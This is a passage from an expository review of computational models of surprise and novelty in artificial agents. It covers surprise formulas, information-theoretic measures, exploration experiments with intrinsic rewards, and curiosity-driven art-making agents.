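Macedo and Cardoso matched these steps to the Bielefeld stages. Choosing a building corresponds to the interruption and the shift of attention, visiting it to the analysis, and changing the counts to the revision of beliefs. The match is loose at the later stages because S-EUNE analyses a surprising building only by visiting it, without looking for causes, and revises its beliefs only by updating counts. If the next steep-roofed building is a post office, the probability of a hotel falls from 12 in 20 (0.60) to 12 in 21 (0.57), regardless of how surprising the post office was.

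### From probability to surprise

The program also had to calculate how surprising an event was. In 2001 Macedo and Cardoso used the simplest candidate, 1 − P, where P is the probability that the agent gave the event. Like human surprise in earlier studies, this value rises steadily as events become less expected. For a whole building, the program averaged the probabilities of the parts, each calculated assuming the other parts were as observed.

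If three candidates in an election each have a one-in-three chance of winning, this formula, 1 − P, gives a surprise of 0.67 whoever wins, even though no result would surprise anyone. The fault is more obvious in a lottery with a thousand tickets, where each ticket has a probability of 0.001 and the formula gives almost the maximum surprise to whichever number is drawn.

Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, worked through seven alternatives. They began with two possible outcomes, where an outcome seems unsurprising if its probability P is at least 0.5. This suggests setting surprise to 1 − P when P is below 0.5 and to zero otherwise. The rule fails for three equally likely candidates, because each has a probability below 0.5 and any winner would therefore count as surprising. The next version moves the cut-off to 1/n, where n is the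 number of possible outcomes. A variant measures how far P falls short of 1/n, which limits surprise to 1/n.

Another measure of surprise, Pmax − P, subtracts the probability of what happened from the probability of the most likely outcome. The result is how much more probable the event would have had to be to cause no surprise. The most likely outcome always scores zero, and the maximum of 1 occurs only when the agent was certain of a different outcome.

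Another candidate, from information theory, is log₂(1/P), which measures surprise in bits. It has no upper limit. An event with a probability of 0.01 scores 6.6 bits, and an impossible one scores infinity. Macedo and colleagues therefore also considered dividing this measure by 10. The last candidate, log₂(1 + Pmax − P), is a curve that at first rises faster than the straight line of Pmax − P.

The candidate formulas give quite different results for an election in which A has a 0.55 probability of winning, B has 0.40 and C has 0.05. The last column shows the score for any winner when all three are equally likely to win.

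| Formula for surprise | A wins | B wins | C wins | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − P | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1 − P if P is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1 − P if P is below 1/n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1/n − P if P is below 1/n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Pmax − P | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| log₂(1/P) | 0.86 | 1.32 | 4.32 | 1.58 |
| log₂(1/P) ÷ 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
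| log₂(1 + Pmax − P) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0 |

Only the two formulas that use Pmax handle the tie and also give no surprise for the favourite, a little for B and a lot for C. The rules with a cut-off at 1/n treat a win for B as no more surprising than a win for A, because B's probability of 0.40 is above one third.

### Do people's ratings agree?

Macedo and Cardoso tested 1 − P in 2001 by giving S-EUNE and 60 people two sets of 40 quiz items, one using sequences of symbols and the other using buildings. Some items left out a symbol or a building's function. For these, the participants stated what they expected, learned the answer and then rated their surprise. For the complete items, they rated their surprise at one part and then stated what they would have expected there.

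With symbols, the program's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.065 for single elements and 0.022 for whole sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. With buildings, the gap for single parts was 0.47, even with the largest memory for which Macedo and Cardoso reported results. They thought the most likely reason was that people's knowledge of buildings differs from S-EUNE's, and the match did improve as the agent's memory grew. The gap for whole buildings was only 0.05, but this is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the program averages over the parts and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

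The 2004 study removed the difference in knowledge by feeding each person's own probability estimates into the formulas. Ten people read 20 short scenarios about elections and sports matches with two to four contestants. They estimated the probability of each result and rated how surprised they would be by the one that occurred. The researchers then compared the formulas' output with each person's surprise ratings.

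| Formula | Average gap from the human rating | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − P | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 1 − P, cut off at 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1 − P, cut off at 1/n | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1/n − P, cut off at 1/n | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Pmax − P | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| log₂(1 + Pmax − P) | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The published table gives two participants a correlation of .07 with the best formula. These must be misprints for .97, since the average is printed as 0.98 and would be 0.80 if .07 were correct. The formula 1 − P did badly mainly because it predicts some surprise when the favourite wins, but people reported none. They also reported none when either of two joint favourites won.

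This is good evidence that the likeliest alternative matters in situations like these, but much weaker evidence for the logarithm. Macedo and colleagues chose the curved formula after seeing the ratings, then tested it on the same ratings. Its advantage over the straight version is small, as the two never differ by more than 0.09. They left out both versions of log₂(1/P) because its range differs from that of the human scale. That is a fair reason not to compare average gaps, but a correlation does not depend on the scale. The sample was also tiny, and at least some of the items asked people to imagine a result and rate how surprised they would be, which may reflect their ideas about surprise more than surprise itself.

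In a larger follow-up by Reisenzein and Macedo, participants reacted to the real outcomes of quiz answers and monetary lotteries. The analysis was unfinished and unpublished when Macedo, Cardoso and Reisenzein described it in *A Surprise-based Agent Architecture* (2006). The preliminary results supported the earlier conclusions only in part. The probability of the alternatives again affected surprise, but the effect was fairly weak and seemed to occur only in particular situations. The election formula may therefore be useful mainly for contests with a clear favourite. For many other events, an agent using the older formula, 1 − P, might match people's surprise about as well.

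### Estimating surprise before the visit

A formula for surprise at an outcome doesn't tell the agent where to go, because it needs the outcome first. Macedo (2006), in *The Exploration of Unknown Environments by Affective Agents*, a doctoral thesis, adds a formula for expected surprise. It multiplies the surprise of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

E = Σ P(i) × log₂(1 + Pmax − P(i))

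For the election with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, this is 0.55 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.58, or about 0.11.

Entropy has a similar form to expected surprise but leads to different choices. If a building has ten equally likely functions, its entropy is 3.3 bits, so an agent that seeks to reduce uncertainty has a strong reason to visit. The expected surprise is zero, because no function is likelier than the others. Macedo adds that when one function is much likelier than the rest, entropy is low but expected surprise is high, but the formula does not really support this. With two possible functions, expected surprise peaks at about 0.15, when the likelier one has a probability of 0.73. At a probability of 0.99, it falls to 0.01, because the other function would be very surprising but almost never occurs.

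Expected surprise about a single unknown feature cannot exceed about 0.29, whatever the probabilities of its possible values. A feature that the agent can already sense and that contradicts its memory can score up to 1. The agent adds the scores for known and unknown features, so a visibly odd building will often score higher than one whose contents are unknown. S-EUNE's successor is more faithful to the Bielefeld model than the phrase "maximise surprise" implies, because much of the time it will be going to investigate something that has already surprised it.

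Adding up the surprise from each feature also has drawbacks. Suppose the agent is certain that a building is a hotel with a steep roof, but it is a home with a flat roof. Each failed expectation scores 1, for a total of 2. Complex objects can therefore score higher than simple ones just because they have more parts. Emiliano Lorini and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who built a rival model, objected that the parts may be connected. If the agent also believes that flat-roofed buildings are usually homes, then seeing the flat roof should lead it to expect a home, and counting both as full surprises exaggerates the total. Macedo's 2009 chapter answers that this holds only if the agent perceives the roof first, because an agent that perceives both at once has no time to revise its expectations.

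### Does seeking surprise help exploration?

Macedo's thesis tested this with simulations. The agent had to explore 12 environments, each with 12 objects in the same 12 positions. The simplest environment had three different objects among the twelve, while in the most complex no two objects were completely alike. The agent explored each environment once with a short visual range and once with a long one, which made 24 problems.

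Three motives could guide the agent, alone or together. *Surprise* worked as described above. *Curiosity* was an object's difference from the most similar one in memory plus the entropy of its unknown features. *Hunger* stood for the need to recharge a battery. The agent used one unit of energy for each cell of the map it crossed, so hunger made distant targets less attractive. If a trip would leave the agent without enough energy to reach a charging point, hunger overrode the other motives.

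For comparison, the agent also ran with random exploration and with a conventional robot-mapping strategy, which weighs the information a place is expected to provide against its distance. The table shows how much more (+) or less (−) time each strategy took than the conventional one, averaged over the 24 problems.

| What guided the agent | Map the whole area | Visit every object | Visit one of each different object |
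|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | +103.2 | +208.8 | +111.0 |
| Curiosity | +20.1 | +18.9 | −1.9 |
| Surprise and curiosity | +18.0 | +17.1 | −2.5 |
| Surprise | +13.9 | +9.8 | +2.8 |
| Curiosity and hunger | +4.4 | +6.3 | −1.3 |
| Surprise, curiosity and hunger | +3.6 | +5.6 | −3.0 |
| Surprise and hunger | −5.0 | −5.8 | −3.6 |
| Hunger | −28.0 | −31.6 | −15.2 |

Surprise alone was far better than chance but clearly worse than the conventional strategy at mapping the area (p = .001). The agent's paths were erratic. It would cross the map to reach an odd building, passing others it would have to return to later. A long visual range could make this worse by bringing more distant odd buildings into view. Macedo also assumed that the edges of the known map cause no surprise, so an agent driven only by surprise had no reason to look beyond them.

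Adding hunger straightened the paths. Surprise and hunger together did slightly better than the conventional strategy, though the difference could be chance (p = .098 for the whole area). Hunger alone did better still, by 23 units when the task was to map the whole area. On that task, surprise only slowed down an agent that would otherwise have gone to the nearest unexplored place each time.

Surprise combined with hunger did better than curiosity combined with hunger, but this is also weak evidence for the value of surprise. Macedo's explanation is that surprise scores tend to be lower than curiosity scores, so hunger has more influence when it is paired with surprise. The low ceiling on expected surprise fits this explanation. If it is right, multiplying the curiosity score by a small constant might have removed the difference.

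These results also depend on a single arrangement of objects. The 12 positions were the same in all 24 problems, so the problems were not fully independent. Macedo acknowledges that how well hunger alone performs depends heavily on where the objects are. Going to the nearest place first can work badly if, for instance, it leaves one isolated object far behind.

When the agent only had to find one of each different object, however, surprise alone was about as fast as the conventional strategy (p = .591). In the environments with the least variety, it was significantly faster, as were curiosity alone and every combination except surprise with hunger. This makes sense because in a place with only three different objects, most visits are to duplicates. An agent that passes over buildings like those it already knows avoids those trips, while one that always goes to the nearest building makes them.

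Macedo and colleagues report a similar advantage in simulations where the agent's main goal was to find artistically or scientifically creative objects. They suggest that a surprise-driven program could explore a museum or search the scientific literature for unusual ideas. They give no figures for the simulation result, and it may be partly true by definition. Macedo's thesis treats surprise as one of the marks of a creative object, so an agent that looks for surprising things will naturally do well at finding such objects.

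A better memory might have helped the surprise-driven agent in all these tasks, since its forecasts depend on the cases it has stored. In another experiment, Macedo kept the agent at its starting point and had it fill in the map from a single look and its memory of similar places. Its errors fell as the memory grew from zero to twelve cases, with little improvement after four or five, and they stayed higher in more varied environments. Macedo asks whether the emotional strategies would have done better in the main trials if the agent had started with a rich memory from similar environments, but the trials did not test this.

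### Surprise as a reason to change one's mind

Lorini and Castelfranchi started from the same psychology but gave surprise a different role. Their model, which Macedo's 2009 chapter compares with S-EUNE, separates expectations the agent is currently checking from those in the background and gives each its own kind of surprise.

Suppose Mary is waiting for Bob in her office. Someone knocks, and Bill comes in instead. Her *mismatch-based surprise* is proportional to how strongly she expected Bob. She may also feel *astonishment*, proportional to how strongly she would have denied, had she thought about it, that Bill was coming. If she gave Bob a probability of 0.7 and Bill only 0.01, because she believed Bill was at a conference abroad, the two values are 0.7 and 0.99 before weighting. The weight k, between 0 and 1, is larger when the expectation matters to her goals. Macedo and Cardoso's later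 formula gives one number for the whole event, log₂(1 + 0.7 − 0.01), or 0.76, and does not include her goals.

Keeping the two apart is useful because Mary has two beliefs to correct, one about Bob and one about Bill. But astonishment is still 1 − P, with a weight, so it makes the same mistake about the three equal candidates. One way to avoid this is to replace probability with possibility theory, which measures how consistent an event is with what the agent knows. If nothing the agent knows counts against any of the three candidates, all three are fully possible, and the agent's astonishment is zero whoever wins.

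The model also has a third reaction, *disorientation*, which arises when a rule linking two things fails. For example, a traveller may believe that a certain airline's website always has cheap flights to London. If the only flight there costs 500 euros, the traveller has to reconsider that belief as well as the price of one ticket. S-EUNE uses such rules to form its predictions but has no separate response when they fail.

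The deeper difference is in how the agents use surprise. Lorini and Castelfranchi's model does not estimate future surprise, so their agent cannot seek it out. Lorini and Piunti implemented part of the model, using surprise to decide when the agent should revise its beliefs. Their agent ignores information irrelevant to its current task and reconsiders its beliefs only when something relevant contradicts an expectation it is checking, so it does not have to re-examine everything it knows after each observation. Castelfranchi and colleagues also proposed that surprise should make an agent more cautious in risky surroundings, which is nearly the opposite of S-EUNE's response.

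This use of surprise suits a changing world, where beliefs that were once correct go out of date. The 2009 chapter argues that any agent with limited resources needs a surprise mechanism in such a world. Macedo's exploration trials did not test that argument, because the environments contained only the objects to be explored and no other agents that might alter them. An agent on an errand to the post office would benefit from noticing that the building is now a hotel, but not from crossing town to inspect a round window, as S-EUNE might.

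## How novelty and surprise differ

The Manchester filter relies on memory alone, while S-EUNE also makes forecasts. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that this is the general difference between novelty and surprise. A stimulus is novel if the agent finds nothing close enough to it in memory, and surprising if it differs from what the agent expected.

Expectations also come from past experience, so surprise depends indirectly on memory. But an agent with a working predictor does not have to search its memory. A neural network that has learned to forecast the next sensor reading computes the forecast from the current one, and stores its past experience only in the strengths of its connections. It compares the forecast with the actual reading in the same way whether that reading is familiar or new. Barto and colleagues write, "Something can be unanticipated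 without being un-experienced."

Novelty and surprise also support different kinds of learning. Novelty is a reason to store something, and surprise is a reason to correct a prediction. An effect called blocking illustrates the difference. Suppose an animal has learned that a light comes just before a puff of air to the eye. The experimenter then presents the light together with a tone, followed by the same puff, and the animal fails to learn that the tone predicts the puff. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains this with the formula

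ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here ΔV is the change in how strongly the tone predicts the puff, V is the combined prediction from the light and the tone, and λ is the strongest prediction that the puff can support. The constants α and β set the speed of learning. If the light already predicts the puff fully, V equals λ, so the puff is not surprising and the tone gains no predictive strength, even though it is new.

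### Three measures and a coin

The most common measure of surprise comes from information theory. *Shannon surprise*, or surprisal, is

S = −log₂ P(x | c)

where P(x | c) is the probability the agent gave to event x in context c. It is the same quantity as log₂(1/P), one of the formulas Macedo and colleagues considered. Its average over all possible outcomes is the entropy.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed a different measure, *Bayesian surprise*. Their agent spreads its belief over several possible models of the world, and an observation is surprising if it shifts that belief. If P(M) is the agent's belief in model M before it receives the data D, and P(M | D) is its belief afterwards, then

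B = Σ P(M | D) log [P(M | D) / P(M)]

This sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the observation changes none of the beliefs.

*Information gain*, taken literally, is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which model is right:

G = H(before) − H(after)

where H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs.

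To see how the three differ, suppose an agent knows nothing about how a coin is weighted, so it treats every chance of heads, θ, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability it assigns to tails on the next flip is then the number of tails so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. After nine heads in a row, that probability is 1/11.

The tenth flip comes up tails. The Shannon surprise is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Bayesian surprise depends on the agent's whole belief about θ, which was 10θ⁹ before the flip and is 110θ⁹(1 − θ) after it. The ratio of the new belief to the old is 11(1 − θ). Averaging the natural logarithm of this ratio over the new belief gives 2.40 − 2.02, or about 0.38 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

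The table compares this flip with three others. The coin known to be fair has landed heads 500 times in a thousand flips.

| | First flip of an unknown coin | Heads after nine heads | Tails after nine heads | Next flip of a coin known to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise (bits) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 3.46 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian surprise (nats) | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.38 | 0.0005 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.44 | 0.0005 |

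An agent that knows nothing about its coin and an agent that has studied its coin for a thousand flips both give heads a probability of one half. Shannon surprise depends only on that probability, so it is exactly 1 bit for both agents when they see heads. Bayesian surprise is nearly 400 times higher for the first agent, because it has more to learn about its coin.

Information gain is negative in the table because the tails left the agent less certain than before. After nine heads, the agent was fairly sure that the coin was heavily biased, and the tails shifted its beliefs a good deal but also spread them out. Averaged over both possible results of the tenth flip, however, Bayesian surprise and information gain are equal, at 0.038 nats. The choice between them therefore makes no difference to an agent that uses the average to decide whether another flip is worthwhile. It makes a large difference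 to an agent that receives the measure as a reward after each flip, because with literal information gain the agent would receive a negative reward for the most instructive result. This may be why many researchers who write "information gain" compute a divergence.

Bayesian surprise also comes later in learning than prediction error. A prediction error drives the agent's correction, and Bayesian surprise measures that correction after the agent has made it.

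### Eighteen definitions

Many other formulas carry the name "surprise". Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, analysed ten measures from neuroscience, psychology and machine learning. These became eighteen definitions, because several measures need a second version for an agent that thinks its world may suddenly change. The taxonomy sorts them by what they quantify:

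- **Prediction surprise** is how wrong a forecast was, or how unlikely the event was. Shannon surprise belongs here, and so do ordinary prediction errors.
- **Change-point detection surprise** is how strongly the event suggests that the world has changed.
- **Confidence-corrected surprise** counts a failed forecast for more if the agent was confident.
- **Information gain surprise** is how much the agent's beliefs or predictions moved. Bayesian surprise belongs here.

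The main measure of change is the event's probability under the agent's original beliefs divided by its probability under the current ones. For tails after nine heads, this is 0.5 divided by 1/11, or 5.5. If the agent had thought there was a 1% chance that someone had just swapped the coin for another unknown one, it should raise that to about 5%. For the coin known to be fair, the ratio is 1, so another flip is no evidence of a swap.

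The confidence-corrected measure compares the agent's current belief with the belief a complete beginner would form from the latest observation alone. For the fair coin, every flip scores about 2.7 nats, and the score keeps rising as the agent becomes more certain that the coin is fair, even though its predictions are already as good as they can be.

Even the information-gain measures can give different values for the same observation. Modirshanechi and colleagues take the divergence from the old belief to the new one, the reverse of the direction used above, which gives 0.53 nats for the tails. Another of their measures, postdictive surprise, uses only the change in what the agent predicts next. It is just 0.024 nats here, because the predicted chance of tails rose only from 1/11 to 2/12, even though the agent's beliefs about the coin changed considerably.

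The taxonomy also groups the measures by how much of the agent's belief they require, which is probably more useful to someone building a robot. A program that predicts a single value, such as four metres of clear corridor, can compute the size of its error but not Shannon surprise, which requires a probability for each possible reading. Bayesian surprise also requires the program to represent uncertainty about its own model.

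Some of these measures always rise and fall together, so they rank events in the same order, and an experiment that depends only on the ranking cannot distinguish them. One example is Shannon surprise and 1 − P, the original formula of Macedo and Cardoso. Their later formula is not among the eighteen measures.

### Four hard cases

Barto and colleagues give examples in which measures of novelty and surprise differ. A first encounter with something the agent had no expectation about is a difficult case. They suggest that novelty may always come with surprise, at least in an agent that is always predicting something. Such an agent cannot have predicted a thing it has never met, so it must have predicted something else, and that prediction fails. Nobody knows whether animals are always predicting, but for a machine, anyone can check the program. The Manchester filter, for example, contains no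 predictor, so it can register novelty but never surprise.

An agent that predicts can still lack the right category. If the coin lands on its edge and the agent has allowed only for heads and tails, it gives that event a probability of zero. Shannon surprise is infinite, and the agent cannot update its beliefs, because none of its models could have produced the result. A memory-based detector such as the Grow-When-Required network handles this case better, because it would add a node for the new reading.

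Conversely, something familiar can be surprising when it appears out of order. In a common laboratory test, people listen to a series of identical tones and then hear a cow moo. The moo is surprising but not new, since they have heard cows before. One of Peter Schickele's comic pieces quotes a theme from a Beethoven symphony but replaces Beethoven's very unusual continuation with a banal one. Listeners laugh, surprised by the banal continuation because they were expecting the unusual one.

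Still, "moo after tones" might be a new combination, and a memory that stores whole sequences can detect that this one is missing. Adding coordinates to the input had a similar effect in Pitonakova and Bullock's simulated robots. The same event can therefore register as novelty in one machine and surprise in another. Barto and colleagues accept that researchers cannot always tell which one a brain has detected without knowing the mechanism.

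Shannon surprise is no better than 1 − P for a fair lottery, because it gives every result the same high score, about 10 bits with a thousand tickets. The winning number may well be novel too, if it has never come up before. But Bayesian surprise is zero for an agent that is certain the draw is fair, since no result can change its beliefs.

People would be astonished if a lottery drew 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 but not if it drew 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, although both results have the same Shannon surprise (23.7 bits when six numbers are drawn from 49). Günther Palm, who devised the example, proposed measuring surprise by the probability of getting *any* result that fits the same description. Only two results are as simple as the first (the six lowest numbers and the six highest), while millions fit the description "no obvious pattern". Barto and colleagues found this intriguing but were not sure how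 it relates to the other measures.

Bayesian surprise offers one possible link, if the agent is not quite certain that the draw is fair. Suppose it initially sees a one-in-a-million chance that someone has rigged the draw to produce 1 to 6. If those numbers come up, the chance rises to about 93%. The other sequence has no such rival explanation, so it barely changes the agent's beliefs.

When an agent watches television static on a tiny screen of 64 random black or white pixels, every frame has a Shannon surprise of 64 bits, however long the agent watches. An agent rewarded for Shannon surprise therefore has a reason to watch forever, which is one way that noise can trap curious machines. Bayesian surprise fades as the agent comes to believe that the frames are random. More generally, an event that is equally improbable under every model the agent considers will not change its beliefs. Novelty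 depends on what the agent's memory records about each frame. A detector that stores every pixel will classify each frame as new, but one that records only average brightness will soon classify them all as familiar.

### How the terms get mixed up

Researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Barto and colleagues quote a 2003 review by Marsland that uses an "unexpected perception" to explain why novelty detection is useful. Palm uses "novelty" for roughly what others call Shannon surprise. *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* points out that "surprise" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an emotion, with bodily and mental effects, or a number that measures how unlikely some data were.

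Wu's survey describes a robot by Uğur and colleagues that learned to classify obstacles by whether it could drive past them. The survey uses "surprise" for the distance between a new scene and the boundary separating the two classes. The program computes this distance before the robot has tried anything, so no expectation has failed. The distance is better described as a measure of uncertainty, because either class is plausible close to the boundary.

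People confuse novelty with surprise partly because many machine-learning programs label an input novel if they estimate its probability to be low, which makes novelty the same as Shannon surprise. Barto and colleagues object that an event that happened once, years ago, may be improbable yet vividly familiar. Their objection is convincing if novelty means complete absence from memory, but weaker if rarity also counts, as it did for Berlyne, because an event met only once is then still fairly novel.

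Novelty as rarity does differ from surprise once context matters. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, defines novelty by how infrequently a person has reached a state, whatever they expected. It defines surprise by how unexpected the state is, given the previous state and the action just taken. For the coin, which has no context, the two can give the same number. They come apart for a robot moving between rooms:

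- The robot has spent half of its visits in the kitchen, so the kitchen's novelty is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. If it gets there through a door that leads to the kitchen only one time in twenty, the surprise is 4.3 bits.
- Only one visit in a hundred has been to the vault, so the vault's novelty is 6.6 bits. If its door always leads there, the surprise is close to zero.

Confusing novelty with surprise can misdirect research. Neuroscientists have described "novelty responses" in cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning. Yet the stimuli were often plain lights and tones, and the responses persisted after many presentations. In related experiments, animals would work to switch a light off about as readily as to switch one on, although darkness offers no new stimulus. Barto and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to surprise. They suspect that nobody had looked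 for the brain circuits that supply the predictions on which surprise depends because the responses had been labeled "novelty".

### Six rewards in the same mazes

The choice of measure also changes how an agent explores. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds. Most of the worlds had 100 states, which can be thought of as locations, arranged as four rooms joined by corridors. Some worlds contained a "sink" room, which was easy to enter and hard to leave. Others had a "source" room with many exits, or a room where actions had partly random results.

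Each agent started without a map, learned where its actions led, and planned ahead to collect as much of its own reward as possible. Three of the rewards were novelty, Shannon surprise and information gain, with novelty defined by rarity. The information-gain reward was the divergence between the agent's predictions before and after each move. The other three were:

- *empowerment*, which favours states where the agent's actions have many different and predictable results;
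- the *maximum occupancy principle*, which rewards unlikely moves and varied choices of action;
- *successor-predecessor exploration*, which favours rarely visited states and the bottlenecks that lead to isolated regions.

The researchers judged the agents on three objectives: how many states they discovered, how accurately they learned where actions led, and how evenly they spread their visits. Across 135 types of world, information gain was on average the best reward for discovery and accuracy, while novelty was the best for spreading visits evenly.

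But the ranking depended heavily on the layout. In worlds with a sink, seeking novelty was best for discovery as well. Agents that sought surprise or information gain tried to test every action, and many of those actions returned them to the sink. In worlds with a source room, testing every action helped these agents build a more accurate map, whereas novelty-seeking agents avoided returning to familiar rooms. Surprise-seeking agents spent much of their time in the random room.

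One test changed only the amount of branching. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovery and accuracy when most of the states formed a straight line, but among the worst when they formed a tree. A novelty-seeking agent sometimes chose a known route to a rarely visited state over an action it had never tried, and so missed whole branches.

Empowerment did badly throughout as a way to explore. An agent cannot predict the result of an action it has not tried, so unexplored regions appear to offer little control and the agent stays where it is. However, empowerment's inventors had mostly assumed an agent that already knows how its world works.

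An agent rewarded for both information gain and novelty came close to the best score on all three objectives in nearly every type of world, and occasionally beat every single-reward agent. Giving the two rewards equal weight worked well, as did giving information gain three quarters of the weight. The agent with the three-quarters weighting also did well when the researchers hid an outside reward in the maze, whether the reward was there from the start or appeared later, and whether or not they told the agent where it was.

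A likely reason is that the two rewards matter at different times. Information gain is large while the agent has untested actions, then shrinks towards zero as its model improves, so an agent driven by it alone eventually moves almost at random. A novelty reward keeps sending the agent to places it has neglected.

Some of these results follow from the definitions. An agent that maximises novelty, defined as rarity, also makes its visits as even as possible in the long run, so its success on that objective is unsurprising. "Close to the best" means close to the best of the six rewards tested. The agents also had perfect memories, exact counts and worlds small enough to plan through, none of which a robot with a camera can rely on. The stronger result is that a single fixed mixture performed well across many layouts, even though each reward alone had clear weaknesses.

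The simulations also show that comparing measures moment by moment can be misleading. When the researchers computed all six rewards for an agent moving at random, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. Yet agents seeking surprise behaved very differently from agents seeking information gain, because of the two, only surprise stayed high in the random room.

### Does novelty itself cause curiosity?

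Psychologists disagree about whether novelty is enough to make a person or animal curious. In their 2023 review, Modirshanechi and colleagues treat an immediate turn towards a new or surprising stimulus as a fundamental form of curiosity. Mice sniff faster at a new odour than at a familiar one, and monkeys look longer at pictures they have not seen before.

By contrast, George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, summarised in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. A little knowledge can increase curiosity by raising new questions, and curiosity fades as those questions are answered. Something completely unfamiliar should therefore arouse little curiosity, because the observer doesn't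 yet know what to ask. Berlyne's finding that people preferred questions about the better-known animals fits this view.

Part of this disagreement is over what "curiosity" means. A mouse can sniff at an odour without having noticed any gap in its knowledge, and someone who reserves the word for noticed gaps would not call that curiosity. But the two sides also predict different things about where people will choose to explore, and experiments can test those predictions.

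The results so far suggest that novelty influences how people explore. In *Novelty is not surprise*, people used novelty to decide where to explore, while surprise changed how quickly they revised what they had learned. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compares novelty, surprise and information gain as explanations of people's choices, and favors novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with partly predictable sequences of events. People stayed longer where they were learning faster, and their choice of where to go next depended both on how much they expected to learn there and on how new it looked.

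Gruaz and colleagues caution that people in the first of these experiments may have followed novelty because it suited the task. The environment closely resembled the researchers' straight-line world, where seeking novelty is a very good strategy. They suggest repeating the experiment in a branching environment, where novelty is a poor guide. If people still followed it there, that would be much better evidence that novelty attracts them for its own sake.

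## Interest as moderate novelty: curious agents that make and judge art

An agent that seeks novelty needs a rule for how much novelty is best. One such rule is the Wundt curve, on which Rob Saunders and John Gero based the Digital Clockwork Muse, a simulated art world they built in 2001. The name refers to the book *The Clockwork Muse*, in which Colin Martindale argued that artistic styles keep changing because audiences get used to what they have seen. In the simulation, a few software agents are both the artists and the audience.

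Art is an unusual test for curious agents because a picture cannot be checked the way a robot's map can be checked against the building it explored. The agents therefore have to choose which pictures to keep by how interesting they find them.

### How the agents make and judge pictures

The simulation follows the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of creativity, which Motz (2025) summarises in *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems*. An individual draws on a *domain*, the stock of existing works, to make something new. A *field* of other people then decides whether the new work joins the domain.

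In the Muse, each agent repeats these steps:

1. **Breeding a picture.** A formula turns the coordinates of each point into a colour. The agent changes a formula at random or combines parts of two, then draws the result on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels.
2. **Extracting edges.** A filter finds the places where brightness changes sharply, and a threshold turns every pixel black or white. Outlines remain and colour disappears.
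3. **Measuring novelty.** The agent compares the edges with the prototypes in its own self-organising map. The distance to the nearest prototype is the picture's novelty.
4. **Computing interest.** The agent passes the novelty through a version of the Wundt curve that peaks at its own preferred level.
5. **Showing the picture.** If the picture is interesting enough, the agent sends it to the others, who judge it with their own maps and curves. A recipient that finds it interesting sends the maker a credit, and the picture can enter the domain.

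An agent's total credit stands for how creative its society considers it. No step involves skill, beauty or meaning.

Saunders and Gero had already built a solitary agent of this kind. It drew spirographs, the looping curves that a pen makes in a toy set of gears. Linkola, Takala and Toivonen write in *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* that the agent made smaller changes to its gear settings when it found a lot of novelty. It therefore spent longer where small adjustments gave varied pictures and moved quickly through the rest.

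### The interest formula

Interest is a reward for novelty minus a punishment for novelty. Each is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to a maximum, and the punishment starts to rise later than the reward. Merrick (2008), in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, uses this form for characters in a game:

I(N) = F₁ / (1 + e^(−ρ₁(2N − m₁))) − F₂ / (1 + e^(−ρ₂(2N − m₂)))

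N is novelty, from 0 to 1. F₁ and F₂ are the largest possible reward and punishment, ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how steeply they rise, and m₁ and m₂ are the values of 2N at which each reaches half its maximum. Merrick set both maxima to 1, both slopes to 10, m₁ to 0.5 and m₂ to 1.5. These settings give the following values:

| Novelty | Reward | Punishment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
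| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The peak is broad, so an agent with these settings treats a wide range of novelty as moderate. Anything with a novelty between about 0.36 and 0.64 scores above 0.9.

Interest also never falls below zero here, because the maximum reward and maximum punishment are equal and the reward always rises first. Merrick describes the low score for very novel events as a kind of caution, but this agent is only indifferent to them. To avoid them, an agent needs a maximum punishment larger than its maximum reward. For example, if F₂ is 1.2, interest at a novelty of 0.95 is −0.18.

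### Complexity, fame and cliques

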